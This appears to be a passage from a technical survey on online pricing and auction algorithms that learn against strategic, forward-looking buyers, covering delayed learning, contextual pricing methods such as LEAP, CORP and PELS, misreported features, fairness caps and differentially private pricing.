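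When the buyer's value is fixed, the seller can fill the waiting rounds with sales. She keeps an interval that contains his value, posts the midpoint once, and then charges a price just below the previous interval for $T_\gamma\log(T_\gamma/\varepsilon)$ rounds. Her later offers do not depend on his answers in those rounds, so he buys. She sets $\varepsilon$ to a quarter of the current interval's width, which makes each new interval three quarters as wide as the last. Each midpoint loses her at most 1, for a total of order $\log T$. Each waiting round loses an amount proportional to the interval's width, and because the widths shrink geometrically, these losses total order $T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$. If she repeated each midpoint throughout the wait, the two quantities would be multiplied instead of added.

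Unlike the penalty rounds in Drutsa's PRRFES, these waiting rounds bring in revenue. In the earlier example with value 0.8, γ = 0.99 and a million rounds, adding up the losses gives the batched search a regret bound of about 3,400, compared with 2,500 for PRRFES. The batched search's bound has a better order for patient buyers, but this does not help here because $\log\log T$ is so small.

### Pricing when values vary

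When values vary, Haghtalab and colleagues use successive elimination, a bandit method that discards options once the evidence against them is strong enough. The seller starts with $K$ evenly spaced prices and repeats three steps.

1. She offers each remaining price once.
2. For each price she computes the average revenue over its $n$ trials, using only answers that are at least $D$ rounds old. She puts a margin of $\sqrt{2\log T/n}+\delta$ on either side, where $\delta$ allows for the buyer's lies.
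3. She drops any price whose upper limit is below the lower limit of another.

The allowance $\delta$ is small if demand is smooth. If $\Pr[v\ge p]$ changes by at most $L$ times any change in price, and the buyer lies only when $v$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the price, the lies change the expected revenue at that price by at most $L\varepsilon$. Phased requires the same smoothness assumption.

A delay means that the seller discovers late that a price is bad. Because she cycles through the $m$ prices that remain, she offers the bad one only about $D/m$ more times before dropping it. Summed over all the prices, this comes to order $D\log K$. If price $i$ earns $\Delta_i$ less per round than the best price on the list, total regret is of order

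$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}+L\varepsilon T+D\log K+\frac{T}{K^2}.$$

The last term is the loss from being limited to $K$ prices when the revenue curve has a single smooth peak. Setting $\varepsilon=1/(LT)$ and $K=(T/\log T)^{1/4}$ gives regret of order $\sqrt T+T_\gamma$, up to logarithms. The buyer's patience now adds to the regret of learning from truthful buyers instead of multiplying it, and the bound no longer has the factor of $T^{1/4}$ found in Mohri and Muñoz Medina's.

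In the example with ten prices, uniform values and γ = 0.9, the delay for a million rounds is 162. A price of 1 never sells, and the seller drops it after about 1,770 trials. The delay adds about 16 trials, which lose her 4 in revenue. At γ = 0.99 the delay is 1,843 rounds, and the extra trials lose her only about 46.

The $\sqrt T$ part cannot be improved, since Kleinberg and Leighton's lower bound holds even when every buyer is truthful. The case for the $T_\gamma$ part is weaker, because its lower bound of $T_\gamma/12$ comes from a buyer whose value never changes. The smoothness assumption excludes such a buyer, so the bound does not prove that a seller facing smoothly varying values must lose that much.

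### When the seller does not know γ

The required delay depends on γ, so the seller needs at least an upper bound on it. Haghtalab and colleagues also give a version that needs no such bound, adapting a technique for learning from corrupted data. The seller runs about $\log_2T$ copies of the algorithm at different speeds. Copy 1 plays every second round, copy 2 every fourth, and so on, so copy $r$ has a built-in delay of $2^r$ rounds. Copies that are too fast may be misled by the buyer's lies, and the seller does not know which copies are slow enough to be reliable.

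Each copy of the learner keeps a set of the possibilities consistent with its own data, such as an interval for the buyer's value. The seller forms a group by starting with the slowest copy and adding faster ones in order for as long as all their sets share a point, then acts on a shared point. The reliable copies' sets all contain the truth, so the group includes every reliable copy. The seller's choice therefore lies in the set of the fastest reliable copy, even if the group also includes misled copies, and that set limits her loss.

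For a fixed value, regret rises from order $\log T+T_\gamma$ to order $\log T\,(\log T+T_\gamma)$, up to smaller logarithms. For varying values, Haghtalab and colleagues say in a short remark that the order remains $\sqrt T+T_\gamma$, though their introduction describes the guarantees for an unknown γ as multiplicative in $T_\gamma$. The practical loss may be larger than the remark suggests. With γ = 0.9 and a million rounds, the first copy slow enough for the proof to apply has a delay of 256 and plays about 3,900 rounds, but in the ten-price example it would need about 17,700 rounds to rule out even a price of 1.

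A seller could instead use a single delay that grows slightly faster than $\log T$, such as $(\log T)^2$, which eventually becomes long enough for any fixed γ. At a million rounds this delay is 191, which is enough for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.99, it would not be enough until about $10^{45}$ rounds.

### Answers near the point of indifference

Approximate best responses harm the leader most when the follower is nearly indifferent between two answers but the leader is not. For example, when the price equals a buyer's fixed value, refusing loses him nothing but loses the seller the whole sale. Smoothly varying values make the problem mild, since the buyer is rarely that close to indifference at any one price. In other games the problem can be severe, and it arises at exactly the strategies the leader would most like to choose.

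Security games show this. A defender divides guards among $n$ targets, and an attacker observes the coverage and chooses where to strike. Suppose there are two targets and one unit of guards. A successful attack on A gains the attacker 1 and loses the defender 1, while a successful attack on B gains him 0.5 and loses her 0.1. An attack succeeds with probability one minus the coverage. The defender does best by covering A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, which gives the attacker an expected 1/3 from either target. She loses 0.067 if he chooses B and 0.333 if he chooses A. He loses nothing by switching to A, so even a very long delay does not protect her at this coverage. She does better to lower B's coverage to 0.31 and raise A's to 0.69. Attacking A then gives him 0.035 less than attacking B, so an attacker who gives up at most 0.01 chooses B, and she loses 0.069.

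Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this is typical. If the defender puts no guards on targets the attacker would not strike anyway, her best coverage is unique. That coverage makes the attacker indifferent among all the targets he could ever be induced to attack, and it minimises his best payoff. Earlier methods ran a separate search for each target, looking for the best coverage under which the attacker strikes it. The new algorithm, Clinch, runs a single search. Each trial uses a coverage in the middle of the remaining possibilities. If the attacker strikes target $y$, the best coverage of $y$ must be at least as high as in that trial, apart from a small allowance for lies. Clinch needs roughly order $n$ trials, while the best earlier method needed order $n^3$. At the end the defender moves slightly away from the point of indifference, as in the example.

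The table gives their results for a leader who knows γ, leaving out logarithms.

| Game | What an approximate best response can do | How the leader learns | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security game with $n$ targets | Change her payoff sharply near indifference | Clinch, in batches | $n(\log T+T_\gamma)$ |
| Strategic classification with $d$ features | Change her loss slightly at any classifier | Gradient descent from observed losses, in $D$ parallel copies | $T_\gamma^{1/4}\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}+d^2$ |
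| Finite game in which the leader mixes $m+1$ actions | Change her payoff sharply near indifference | Random starting points, then a search around each | $T_\gamma\left(\sqrt m/V+T_\gamma m^3\right)$ |

In strategic classification, the leader publishes a scoring rule and the follower alters his features, at some cost, to get a better score. Haghtalab and colleagues' example is a tutoring school that prepares many students for the same exam. The leader's loss changes smoothly with the follower's answer, so a small lie raises it only slightly. Running parallel copies also adds less regret here, because a single copy's regret grows almost as fast as $T$. A delay of 400 rounds multiplies the regret by only about 4.5.

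The bound for finite games has little practical value unless the leader has very few actions. $V$ is the volume of a small ball that must fit, with room to spare, inside the set of mixed actions that make the follower choose the response the leader prefers. Such a ball has almost no volume in many dimensions, and with eleven actions $1/V$ is more than a trillion even in the most favourable game.

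### Later uses of delay

Delay has since become a standard tool for learning from followers who plan ahead. Golrezaei and colleagues had already used it in auctions for items with different features, updating prices only between episodes. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) applies the method of Haghtalab and colleagues to linear contracts. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (2023) uses delay for a principal who lets an agent propose solutions and decides in advance which ones are eligible. If the agent gets at least some minimum payoff from any solution, the principal can work out how long a delay makes him nearly myopic, and her regret then stays constant as $T$ grows.

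In *Learning to Lead*, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) study a harder problem, in which the agent has a private type that changes every round. He reports it to the principal, who sees only his reports and her own rewards. She knows neither his discount factor γ nor the number of rounds $T$. If payoffs lie between $-B$ and $B$ and she waits $\ell$ rounds before using a report, the agent will give up at most $2B\gamma^{\ell}/(1-\gamma)$ by misreporting. While waiting, she either repeats her last policy or uses a dummy policy that treats every report alike. Her regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, with a constant that depends on the game.

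Waiting is only one way to reduce an answer's influence. Haghtalab and colleagues ask whether random delays or added noise would work better. Selecting past bids at random relies on a similar principle.

All these methods need a follower who discounts the future. In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert and Dawkins (2025) drop the restrictions on the follower's strategy and judge the leader by her average result over the types of follower she might meet, not by the worst case. They show that she can gain by learning even when the follower is fully strategic. They compute her best policy with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and develop faster approximations. The gain from learning is consistent with the lower bound of Amin and colleagues, which concerns the worst case and measures the seller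 against a truthful buyer.

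## Prices that depend on the item's features, and auctions with several bidders

So far, when the buyer's value varied from round to round, the seller could only treat the changes as random. Often, the item's features explain part of the variation. An ad exchange, for example, describes the page and the user to the seller. In contextual pricing, the seller uses such features to set a different price for each item.

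Most models make the value a weighted sum of the features. The buyer knows the weights, but the seller has to learn them. Suppose a bootmaker values any user at 0.1, and adds 0.5 if the user has visited its website and 0.2 if the user lives near one of its shops. The four kinds of user are worth 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. If they are equally common, the best single price is 0.6, which earns 0.3 per round on average. A seller who knows the weights can charge the full value and earn 0.45. Strategic regret therefore compares the learning seller's revenue with that of the best rule for turning features into prices, which is a harder standard than the best fixed price.

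### When the features explain the whole value

In *Repeated Contextual Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014), Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed introduced the Learn-Exploit Algorithm for Pricing (LEAP), the first algorithm with regret below order $T$ against a forward-looking buyer in this setting. They assume that the value is exactly the weighted sum, with no random part, and that the items are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

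In the learning phase, the seller draws each price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A truthful buyer with value 0.6 accepts such a price 60 per cent of the time. If the seller counts an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0, his answer equals his value on average, although each answer is very noisy. After every answer, she adjusts her estimate of the weights slightly so that it predicts that answer better. In the exploit phase, she stops learning and charges the predicted value minus a small margin for error.

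If the learning phase lasts $n$ rounds, the seller loses at most $n$ during it. Her predictions are then off by about $1/\sqrt n$, so she needs a margin of that size, which loses her about $T/\sqrt n$ over the rest of a $T$-round game. The two losses balance at $n=T^{2/3}$. In a game of a million rounds, that means 10,000 rounds of learning and regret of order 10,000.

A forward-looking buyer can lie in the learning phase to make the weights look smaller. Because the prices are random, few of them fall very close to his value, so most lies lose him a substantial amount. Amin and colleagues use this to limit the number of lies, much as they did for the Phased algorithm. With γ = 0.9 and 10,000 learning rounds, the buyer tells at most 180 lies with probability 99 per cent. The lies raise the bound on regret to order

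$$T^{2/3}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{\log(1/\gamma)}} .$$

The constants in the proof are so large that the theorem requires a margin of about 1.4 for a million rounds, even with one feature, the most favourable data and γ = 0.9. Since no value exceeds 1, the seller would have to give every item away. The margin falls to 0.1 only in games of about five billion rounds. A real seller would choose a smaller margin, but the theorem's guarantee would then not apply.

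LEAP also learns slowly for a problem without noise. Each answer shows whether the value is above or below the price, which rules out some combinations of weights. In a bisection method, the seller keeps the set of weights that fit all the answers so far and chooses each price to cut this set into two substantial parts, as in binary search but with several unknown numbers.

Bisection is harder when items differ, for two reasons. The seller cannot choose the next item, so its value may depend on a combination of weights about which she has learned little. The set of possible weights can have almost no volume and still be long in that direction. She also cannot punish a refusal by repeating the offer, as she does for a buyer whose value never changes, because the next item is different. *Bisection-Based Pricing for Repeated Contextual Auctions against Strategic Buyer* (Zhiyanov and Drutsa,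 2020) handles the first problem with integral geometry, which measures the size of a shape in ways other than volume, and the second with an improved form of penalty rounds. The method's regret is of order $\log^2T$, or about 190 for a million rounds before constants. This holds for any sequence of items, whereas LEAP needs items that arrive at random.

### When the seller does not know the form of the value

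A weighted sum of the features may be the wrong formula for the buyer's value. For example, nearness to a shop might matter only for users who have visited the website. Amin and colleagues extend LEAP to non-linear values with kernels, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum to transformed features, but the seller must still choose the transformation. Drutsa's *Optimal Non-parametric Learning in Repeated Contextual Auctions with Strategic Buyer* (2020) assumes only that similar items have similar values. If no feature differs by more than $h$ between two items, their values differ by at most $Lh$, where $L$ is a constant the seller knows.

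His algorithm, PELS (Penalized Exploiting Lipschitz Search), divides the space of features into boxes and learns about each box separately. For each box, the seller keeps a lower limit $u$ and an upper limit $w$ on the value of its items. In a box of side $h$, she offers the price $u+\theta Lh$, where θ is at least $2/(1-\gamma)$.

1. If the buyer accepts, she raises the lower limit by $Lh$.
2. If he refuses, she lowers the upper limit to $u+2(\theta+1)Lh$. She then charges 1 for the next $r-1$ items in that box as a penalty.
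3. When the two limits are close enough, she sells a number of items at the lower limit. His answers to these offers have no effect on later prices. She then halves each side of the box and continues with the smaller boxes, which inherit the limits.

The seller moves the limits cautiously because the buyer can now lie by accepting as well as by refusing. With $L=1$ and γ = 0.9, θ is 20 and the first boxes have sides of 1/86. The first price in a box is 20/86, or about 0.23, yet an acceptance raises the lower limit only to 0.012. A buyer might pay more than an item is worth to him to escape the penalty, but not if the items in the box are worth less than 0.012 to him. He would then overpay by nearly 20/86, which is more than he could earn back from later items in the box. A refusal lowers the upper limit only to 0.49, to allow for a buyer who refuses a price below his value.

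The regret is of order $T^{d/(d+1)}$ for $d$ features, the same as for a myopic buyer, and no algorithm can improve on this order. The seller divides the feature space into about $1/h^d$ boxes of side $h$. She loses a roughly constant amount exploring each box, and then an amount proportional to $h$ on every later sale. The two losses balance when $h$ is about $T^{-1/(d+1)}$. Over a million rounds, regret is of order 1,000 with one feature, 10,000 with two and 100,000 with five. Drutsa points out that the seller does not need to know $T$.

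In practice the method suits at most two features. In the example, the seller starts with 86 boxes for one feature and 7,396 for two. For five features she would start with 4.7 billion, so in a million rounds she would hardly ever see two items from the same box.

### Learning from who won: CORP

Both approaches leave no room for chance, although an advertiser's value usually depends partly on things that the seller cannot see. Golrezaei and colleagues add a random term, which they call market noise, and let several bidders compete. Bidder $i$ values item $t$ at

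$$v_{it}=\langle x_t,\beta_i\rangle+z_{it},$$

where $\langle x_t,\beta_i\rangle$ is the sum of the features $x_t$ weighted by his personal weights $\beta_i$, and the noise $z_{it}$ is an independent draw from a distribution $F$. As in the auctions of Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, only the highest bidder can win, and only if he meets his own reserve. If the seller knew the weights, she would set his reserve at the price $y$ that maximises

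$$y\,\bigl(1-F(y-\langle x_t,\beta_i\rangle)\bigr).$$

For example, if the noise is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, the best reserve is 0.35 when the predicted value is 0.5 and 0.25 when it is 0.3.

Their main policy, CORP (Contextual Robust Pricing), assumes that the seller knows $F$ but not the weights. She divides the rounds into episodes of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At the start of each episode, she estimates every bidder's weights from the previous episode and uses these estimates until the episode ends, so a lie cannot affect any reserve until the next episode.

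The seller could estimate the weights by fitting the bids directly, but bidders could distort that estimate without losing money. If a bidder values an item at 0.8 and a rival bids 0.9, he loses whether he bids 0.8 or 0. If the rival bids 0.2 and his reserve is 0.3, he wins and pays 0.3 whether he bids 0.8 or 0.31. In both cases the lower bid would lower the estimate. From his bid, CORP therefore uses only whether he won. For each past round the seller knows the threshold $m$, the larger of his reserve and the highest rival bid, which a truthful bidder beats with probability $1-F(m-\langle x_t,\beta_i\rangle)$. She picks the weights that make his record of wins and losses most likely. A false bid then changes the estimate only if it changes who wins, which usually loses him money.

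The last ingredient is random exploration. In an episode of $\ell$ rounds, each round is an exploration round with probability $1/\ell$. In an exploration round, the seller picks one bidder at random and offers the item only to him, at a random price. This happens once per episode on average, or about 20 times in a million rounds. These rounds make every false bid risky, since a bidder cannot tell which rounds are exploration rounds. The seller doesn't need them to learn the weights.

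Even this tiny risk is enough, because the bidder discounts the future. Suppose there are two bidders, exploration prices are uniform between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In an episode of 524,288 rounds, a bidder who underbids by 0.1 in one round has an expected loss of only about five billionths from the chance of exploration. But any gain comes after the episode ends, when all his later surplus is worth at most 10 to him. Discounted over 204 rounds or more, that surplus is worth less than the expected loss. Underbidding by 0.1 can therefore benefit him only in the last 204 rounds, or 0.04 per cent of the episode.

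For $N$ bidders and $d$ features, regret is of order

$$Nd\left(\log(Td)\log T+\frac{\log^2T}{\log^2(1/\gamma)}\right).$$

The first term is the loss from learning, which the seller would face even if the bidders were truthful. After an episode of $\ell$ rounds, the squared error in her estimates is about $d\log(Td)/\ell$. Near the best reserve, her loss in each round is proportional to this squared error, so she loses about $d\log(Td)$ per bidder over the next episode. There are about $\log_2T$ episodes.

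The second term is the loss from strategic bidding, and it grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon. With one bidder, one feature and a million rounds, the first term is about 190 before constants. The second is about 17,000 at γ = 0.9 and 1.9 million at γ = 0.99, which is more than the total value at stake. The delay method of Haghtalab and colleagues adds a smaller loss when buyers are patient, but unlike CORP, its basic form needs an upper limit on γ.

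CORP also improves on LEAP's treatment of several bidders. For LEAP, Amin and colleagues assumed that the highest value among the bidders is a fixed weighted sum of the item's features, whichever bidder holds it. They consider this fairly unrestrictive, but Golrezaei and colleagues call it a strong assumption. In CORP, each bidder has his own weights.

### What the seller loses by not knowing the noise

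CORP's logarithmic regret depends on knowing $F$. Suppose the seller sells many similar items at 0.35 and finds that 87.5 per cent of them sell. This fits an average value of 0.5 with noise between −0.2 and 0.2, for which the best price is 0.35. It also fits an average value of 0.425 with noise between −0.1 and 0.1, for which the best price is 0.325. She can tell the two cases apart only by trying other prices, which loses revenue.

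Golrezaei and colleagues designed a second policy, CORP-II, for a seller who knows the general shape of the noise, such as uniform or normal, but not its spread. She explores in the first $\sqrt\ell$ rounds of each episode by offering the item to one bidder at a time at a random price. She then estimates the weights and the spread together from the outcomes. Over a million rounds she explores about 2,500 times, compared with 20 under CORP. Regret rises to order $\sqrt T$, and they show that no policy can achieve a lower order, even if the buyers are truthful. Strategic bidding adds only a term of order $\log^3T$.

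Their third policy, SCORP, allows the noise distribution to change from round to round within a set of distributions that the seller knows. She can no longer learn the distribution, but she can still learn the weights, because a uniformly random price sells with a probability proportional to the average value, whatever the noise distribution. LEAP relies on the same fact. Under SCORP, the seller explores for $\ell^{2/3}$ rounds in each episode of length $\ell$, or about 17,600 rounds in total over a million, and her regret is of order $T^{2/3}$.

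SCORP's regret is not directly comparable with the others because its benchmark is weaker: the revenue of a seller who knows the weights but sets each reserve for the worst noise distribution in the set. Suppose the set contains uniform noise of up to 0.1 and uniform noise of up to 0.2 in either direction, and the predicted value is 0.5. The robust reserve is 0.35. If the noise is always the narrower kind, a price of 0.4 would sell every time, so the benchmark earns 0.05 less per round than it could. Over a million rounds, that lost 50,000 would not count as regret.

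A fixed distribution of unknown shape lies between the two cases. For this setting, Golrezaei, Jaillet and Liang (2019), in *Incentive-aware Contextual Pricing with Non-parametric Market Noise*, reduced regret from order $T^{2/3}$ to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. Unlike CORP, their policy, NPAC-S, fits the weights to the bids themselves, which contain far more information than wins and losses. In randomly chosen isolation rounds, the seller offers the item to a single bidder at a random price. With high probability, the number of badly distorted bids therefore grows only logarithmically, too few to spoil an ordinary least-squares fit. The seller also discards all data from before the previous phase. NPAC-S does not need the monotone hazard rate that Kanoria and Nazerzadeh assume, which Golrezaei and colleagues describe as unrealistic for online advertising, but it does assume that all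 bidders have the same weights and differ only in their noise.

All the policies with market noise require items to be drawn at random from a fixed distribution. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2025) allows any sequence of items and several recurring buyers, and its guarantee holds at every equilibrium among the buyers.

### Several bidders whose values never change

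If each bidder's value is the same in every round, there is no noise to learn and the features don't matter. Drutsa's PRRFES algorithm handles one such buyer with regret of order $\log\log T$. It does not carry over directly to an auction, because its limit on lies assumes that a buyer who accepts a price gets the item at that price. A bidder who meets his reserve may still lose to a rival, or win and pay the rival's bid. He may then gain nothing by accepting, so the seller learns little about his value from a refusal.

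*Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) solves this by letting only one bidder compete in each round. The seller sets everyone else's reserve at $1/(1-\gamma_0)$, where $\gamma_0$ is an upper limit on the bidders' discount factors. At $\gamma_0=0.99$ this "barrage" price is 100. Since no value exceeds 1, a bidder who bought once at this price would lose more than he could gain in later rounds, so he stays out. The remaining bidder faces an ordinary posted price, and the seller runs a separate copy of PRRFES for him.

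The bidders still do not know how many more rounds they will take part in, since this depends on their rivals, so a bidder might refuse a price and then change his mind during the penalty. To prevent this, the seller charges 1 during the penalty instead of repeating the refused price, which forces the bidder to decide at the first offer. The limit on lies then has the same form as for a single buyer, and it holds whatever the bidder believes about the others.

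The seller also has to find out who values the item most. Her copies of PRRFES give her a lower and an upper limit on each bidder's value, and she drops a bidder for good when his upper limit falls below someone else's lower limit. A bidder whose value is $g$ below the highest stays for at most $(24+5r)/g$ of his own rounds, where $r$ is the number of penalty rounds. She loses an extra $g$ in each of these rounds, so she loses at most $24+5r$ in total by keeping him, however small $g$ is.

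For $M$ bidders with highest value $\bar v$, total regret is at most

$$M(r\bar v+4)(\log_2\log_2T+2)+(24+5r)(M-1).$$

With three bidders, a highest value of 0.8, γ at most 0.99 and a million rounds, the penalty is 528 rounds and the bound is about 13,400, or 1.7 per cent of the benchmark of 800,000.

The method does not use competition between bidders, which is the main advantage of an auction. If two truthful bidders both value the item at 0.8, a plain second-price auction earns 0.8 from the first round. Drutsa's algorithm learns that value separately from each bidder, and its bound is roughly proportional to the number of bidders. He believes this dependence comes from the method rather than from a flaw in the proof, and he leaves open whether another algorithm could avoid it. He also points out that the $\log\log T$ lower bound comes from a game with one buyer. With two or more bidders,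 a seller might do better by using their competition.

### Buyers who misreport their own features

In all these models, the features describe the item, or a user whom both sides can see, and the buyer can lie only through his purchases and bids. In consumer lending or insurance, the features describe the buyer, and he often reports them himself. A driver can understate his mileage to get a cheaper policy, for example. This kind of lie lowers the price he pays today, so his incentive to misreport doesn't depend on how patient he is or whether he will buy again.

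*Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies buyers who can alter their features at a cost. The seller sees only the altered features and whether each buyer accepts the price. Suppose the price rises by 0.3 for each unit of a reported feature, and changing the report by Δ costs the buyer $\Delta^2/2$. He then understates the feature by 0.3, which saves him 0.09 and costs him 0.045.

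If the seller knows this cost, she can predict the lie and correct for it by adding 0.09 to every price. She needs true features to learn the weights, but she can get them by setting prices that do not depend on the reports. If the noise comes from a known distribution, her regret is of order $\sqrt T$.

The correction protects the seller, but buyers still lie. A buyer who reports honestly now pays 0.09 too much, so every buyer spends 0.045 to understate the feature and gets the price that honest reports would have brought without the correction. Liu and Sun (2025), in *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, criticise the earlier policy for this waste and propose a fairness rule that removes the reason for lying.

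In one model, each buyer belongs to one of two groups, and the seller cannot verify which. Pretending to belong to the other group costs the buyer a fixed amount per unit bought. The seller caps the difference between the two groups' prices for otherwise identical buyers. If the cap is below the cost of pretending, no buyer who knows the prices gains by pretending.

A cap on the price difference between groups can also raise the seller's revenue. Suppose the groups are equally large and demand at price $p$ is $1-p$ in the first group and $0.6-p$ in the second. If buyers report their group truthfully, the best prices are 0.5 and 0.3, which earn 0.17 per buyer. If pretending costs 0.15, everyone in the first group claims to belong to the second, and revenue falls to 0.15. With a cap of 0.1, the best prices are 0.45 and 0.35, nobody pretends, and revenue is 0.1675. The second group is worse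 off, because its price rises from 0.3 to 0.35.

In the exploration phase, the seller charges both groups the same price, so buyers have no reason to hide their group and she can learn each group's demand. Later, buyers judge the price gap from published data, such as the loan records that US law requires many lenders to disclose. Regret is of order $\sqrt T+H(T)$, where $H(T)$ is the loss from buyers who misjudge the gap and misreport anyway. If buyers learn the gap accurately, regret is of order $\sqrt T$, and Liu and Sun prove that no policy can achieve a better order. The benchmark is subject to the same cap, so regret excludes the revenue lost to the cap.

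The case for the model rests partly on reports that property valuations rose sharply when minority homeowners in the United States asked white friends to stand in for them during appraisals. On mortgage data, the paper's policy had on average about 31 per cent less regret than a benchmark policy. The approach is limited in lending, because a cap above zero deters lying but still allows some price difference between groups, and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race at all.

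A seller can also rely more on features she can verify. Zou, Li and Zheng (2026), in *SALE*, separate verified features, such as an insurer's own record of past claims, from self-reported ones, such as mileage, which can be false. For each buyer's exploration round, their seller uses the verified features and what she has learned so far to choose a narrow range of prices. She ignores the buyer's report in that round, so he cannot gain by lying.

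Drawing prices from a narrower range lets the seller earn more while she explores, without biasing what she learns. If a buyer's value is 0.53 and the price is uniform between 0 and 1, she earns 0.14 on average. If it is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, she earns 0.30. Prices from the narrower range sell 65 per cent of the time, so her estimate of the value, 0.4 plus 65 per cent of the range's width, is still 0.53. This works only if the range contains the value. An early mistake in the weights could therefore lead to ranges that miss the value and then to biased data, but Zou and colleagues prove that with high probability the policy recovers from such mistakes.

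After exploring, the seller corrects the reported features for the lies she expects, as before. The correction is exact only because the model gives every buyer the same cost of misreporting. If some buyers had a lower cost than others, she would overcharge those who lie less than she expects and undercharge those who lie more. The model is otherwise more general than earlier ones. The seller need not know the noise distribution, there may be thousands of features of which only a few matter, and the same buyers may return. Regret still grows more slowly than $T$.

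### Assumptions and rates

The table omits logarithmic factors that multiply powers of $T$, and the discount factor and the numbers of bidders and features are held fixed. In the rows without noise, the benchmark is the buyer's full value, or the highest value among the bidders if there are several. In the other rows, it is the revenue from the best price given the features.

| Policy or source | How buyers can mislead the seller | What determines a buyer's value | Noise | Order of regret |
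|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Purchases | Weighted sum of features | None | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Bisection pricing | Purchases | Fixed function of features | None | $\log^2T$ |
| PELS | Purchases | Any function that gives similar items similar values | None | $T^{d/(d+1)}$ |
| CORP | Bids | Weighted sum, with different weights for each bidder | Known distribution | $\log^2T$ |
| CORP-II | Bids | As for CORP | Known shape, unknown spread | $\sqrt T$ |
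| SCORP | Bids | As for CORP | Changes within a known set | $T^{2/3}$, against a robust benchmark |
| NPAC-S | Bids | Weighted sum, with the same weights for all bidders | Unknown shape | $\sqrt T$ |
| Drutsa's auction algorithm | Bids | One fixed value per bidder | None | $\log\log T$ |
| Liu and colleagues | Reported features | Features | Known distribution | $\sqrt T$ |
| Liu and Sun | Reported group | Features and true group | Unknown distribution | $\sqrt T+H(T)$, against a benchmark with the same cap |
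| Zou and colleagues | Unverified features only | Weighted sum of a few among many features | Unknown shape | Below $T$ |

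## Limiting the effect of any single bid

A delay postpones the gain from a lie until an impatient buyer no longer cares about it. A seller can instead keep any single bid from having much effect on later prices. A bidder who misstates his value then risks a loss today for a tiny chance of a better price later.

A single bid can change the price a lot even when the seller has collected many bids. Suppose she charges whatever price would have earned the most on all past bids, and she has 500,000 bids of 1 and 499,999 bids of 0.5. A price of 1 would have earned 500,000 and a price of 0.5 would have earned 499,999.5, so she charges 1. If one of the high bidders had bid 0.5 instead, a price of 1 would have earned only 499,999, so she would charge 0.5, half as much. Deng, Lavi and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*,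 study how far such a price falls when bidders change several past bids.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy began as a way to publish statistics without exposing anyone in the data. A randomised algorithm $A$ is η-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one entry and any set $S$ of results,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\eta}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S].$$

When η is small, changing one entry hardly affects the probability of any result. A looser version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. Any calculation that uses only the result is equally private.

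*Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) shows that this property also limits the incentive to lie. Suppose the seller in the example chooses each of the two prices $p$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta R(p)/2}$, where $R(p)$ is what $p$ would have earned on past bids. At η = 0.001, the changed bid lowers the probability of the high price only from 50.006 to 49.994 per cent. The survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) shows that, with $n$ bids, this kind of random choice earns within order $\log n/\eta$ of the best price's revenue.

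If a truthful bidder expects a surplus of $U$ from later rounds, a lie can raise it to at most $e^\eta U$. He therefore gains at most $(e^\eta-1)U$, which is about $\eta U$ when $\eta$ is small. With $\eta = 0.001$, an effective horizon of 10 rounds and a surplus of at most 1 per round, the gain is at most about 0.01.

But even a small gain is enough reason for a buyer to bid falsely when the false bid changes neither who wins nor what he pays. The seller therefore also needs to set random prices occasionally, as CORP does, to make every false bid risky.

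### Noisy totals and random prices

*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) combines the two ideas. One bidder arrives each round and bids before he sees the price. If his bid is at least the price, he pays the price. Bidders may return, and their values may vary in any way. The seller uses prices that are multiples of a small number α. Each round, with probability α, she draws a price at random. Otherwise, she adds random noise to each price's past revenue and charges the price with the highest total.

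The random prices make large lies costly. If a bidder bids more than 2α below his value, then with probability about α² the random price is the one just above his bid, and he misses a surplus of at least α. The lie therefore costs him at least $\alpha^3/2$ on average. If he takes part in at most τ rounds, the noise limits his later gain from the lie to $2\eta\tau$. Setting $\eta=\alpha^3/(4\tau)$ makes lies this large unprofitable, so bids stay within 2α of the true values. For a bidder who discounts the future, $T_\gamma$ replaces τ.

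This works only if modest noise is enough to hide a bid. Each bid enters every later total, so if the seller added fresh noise to each total, she would need far more noise in a long game. Huang and colleagues instead store noisy partial sums and combine them to get each total. The total for the first 14 rounds, for example, combines the sums for rounds 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Each bid enters only about $\log_2T$ stored sums, which is about 20 when the game lasts a million rounds, so noise of order 1/η is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

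A bidder who lies today may also bid differently tomorrow, so the histories with and without the lie can differ in more than one entry. Private prices alone therefore don't guarantee that the lie has little effect. Huang and colleagues address this by holding his later plan fixed and treating everything after the current round, including other bidders' replies, as a calculation from the seller's private record. This argument requires each bidder to see only his own results.

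Up to logarithmic factors, regret against the best fixed price is of order $\tau^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, or $T_\gamma^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ with discounting. The same rates hold if the seller sees only purchases. With τ = 100 and a million rounds, the formula gives 100,000, but it omits large constants. At α = 0.1, the proof requires noise hundreds of times larger than any possible revenue total, so the guarantee is meaningful only in games of many billions of rounds.

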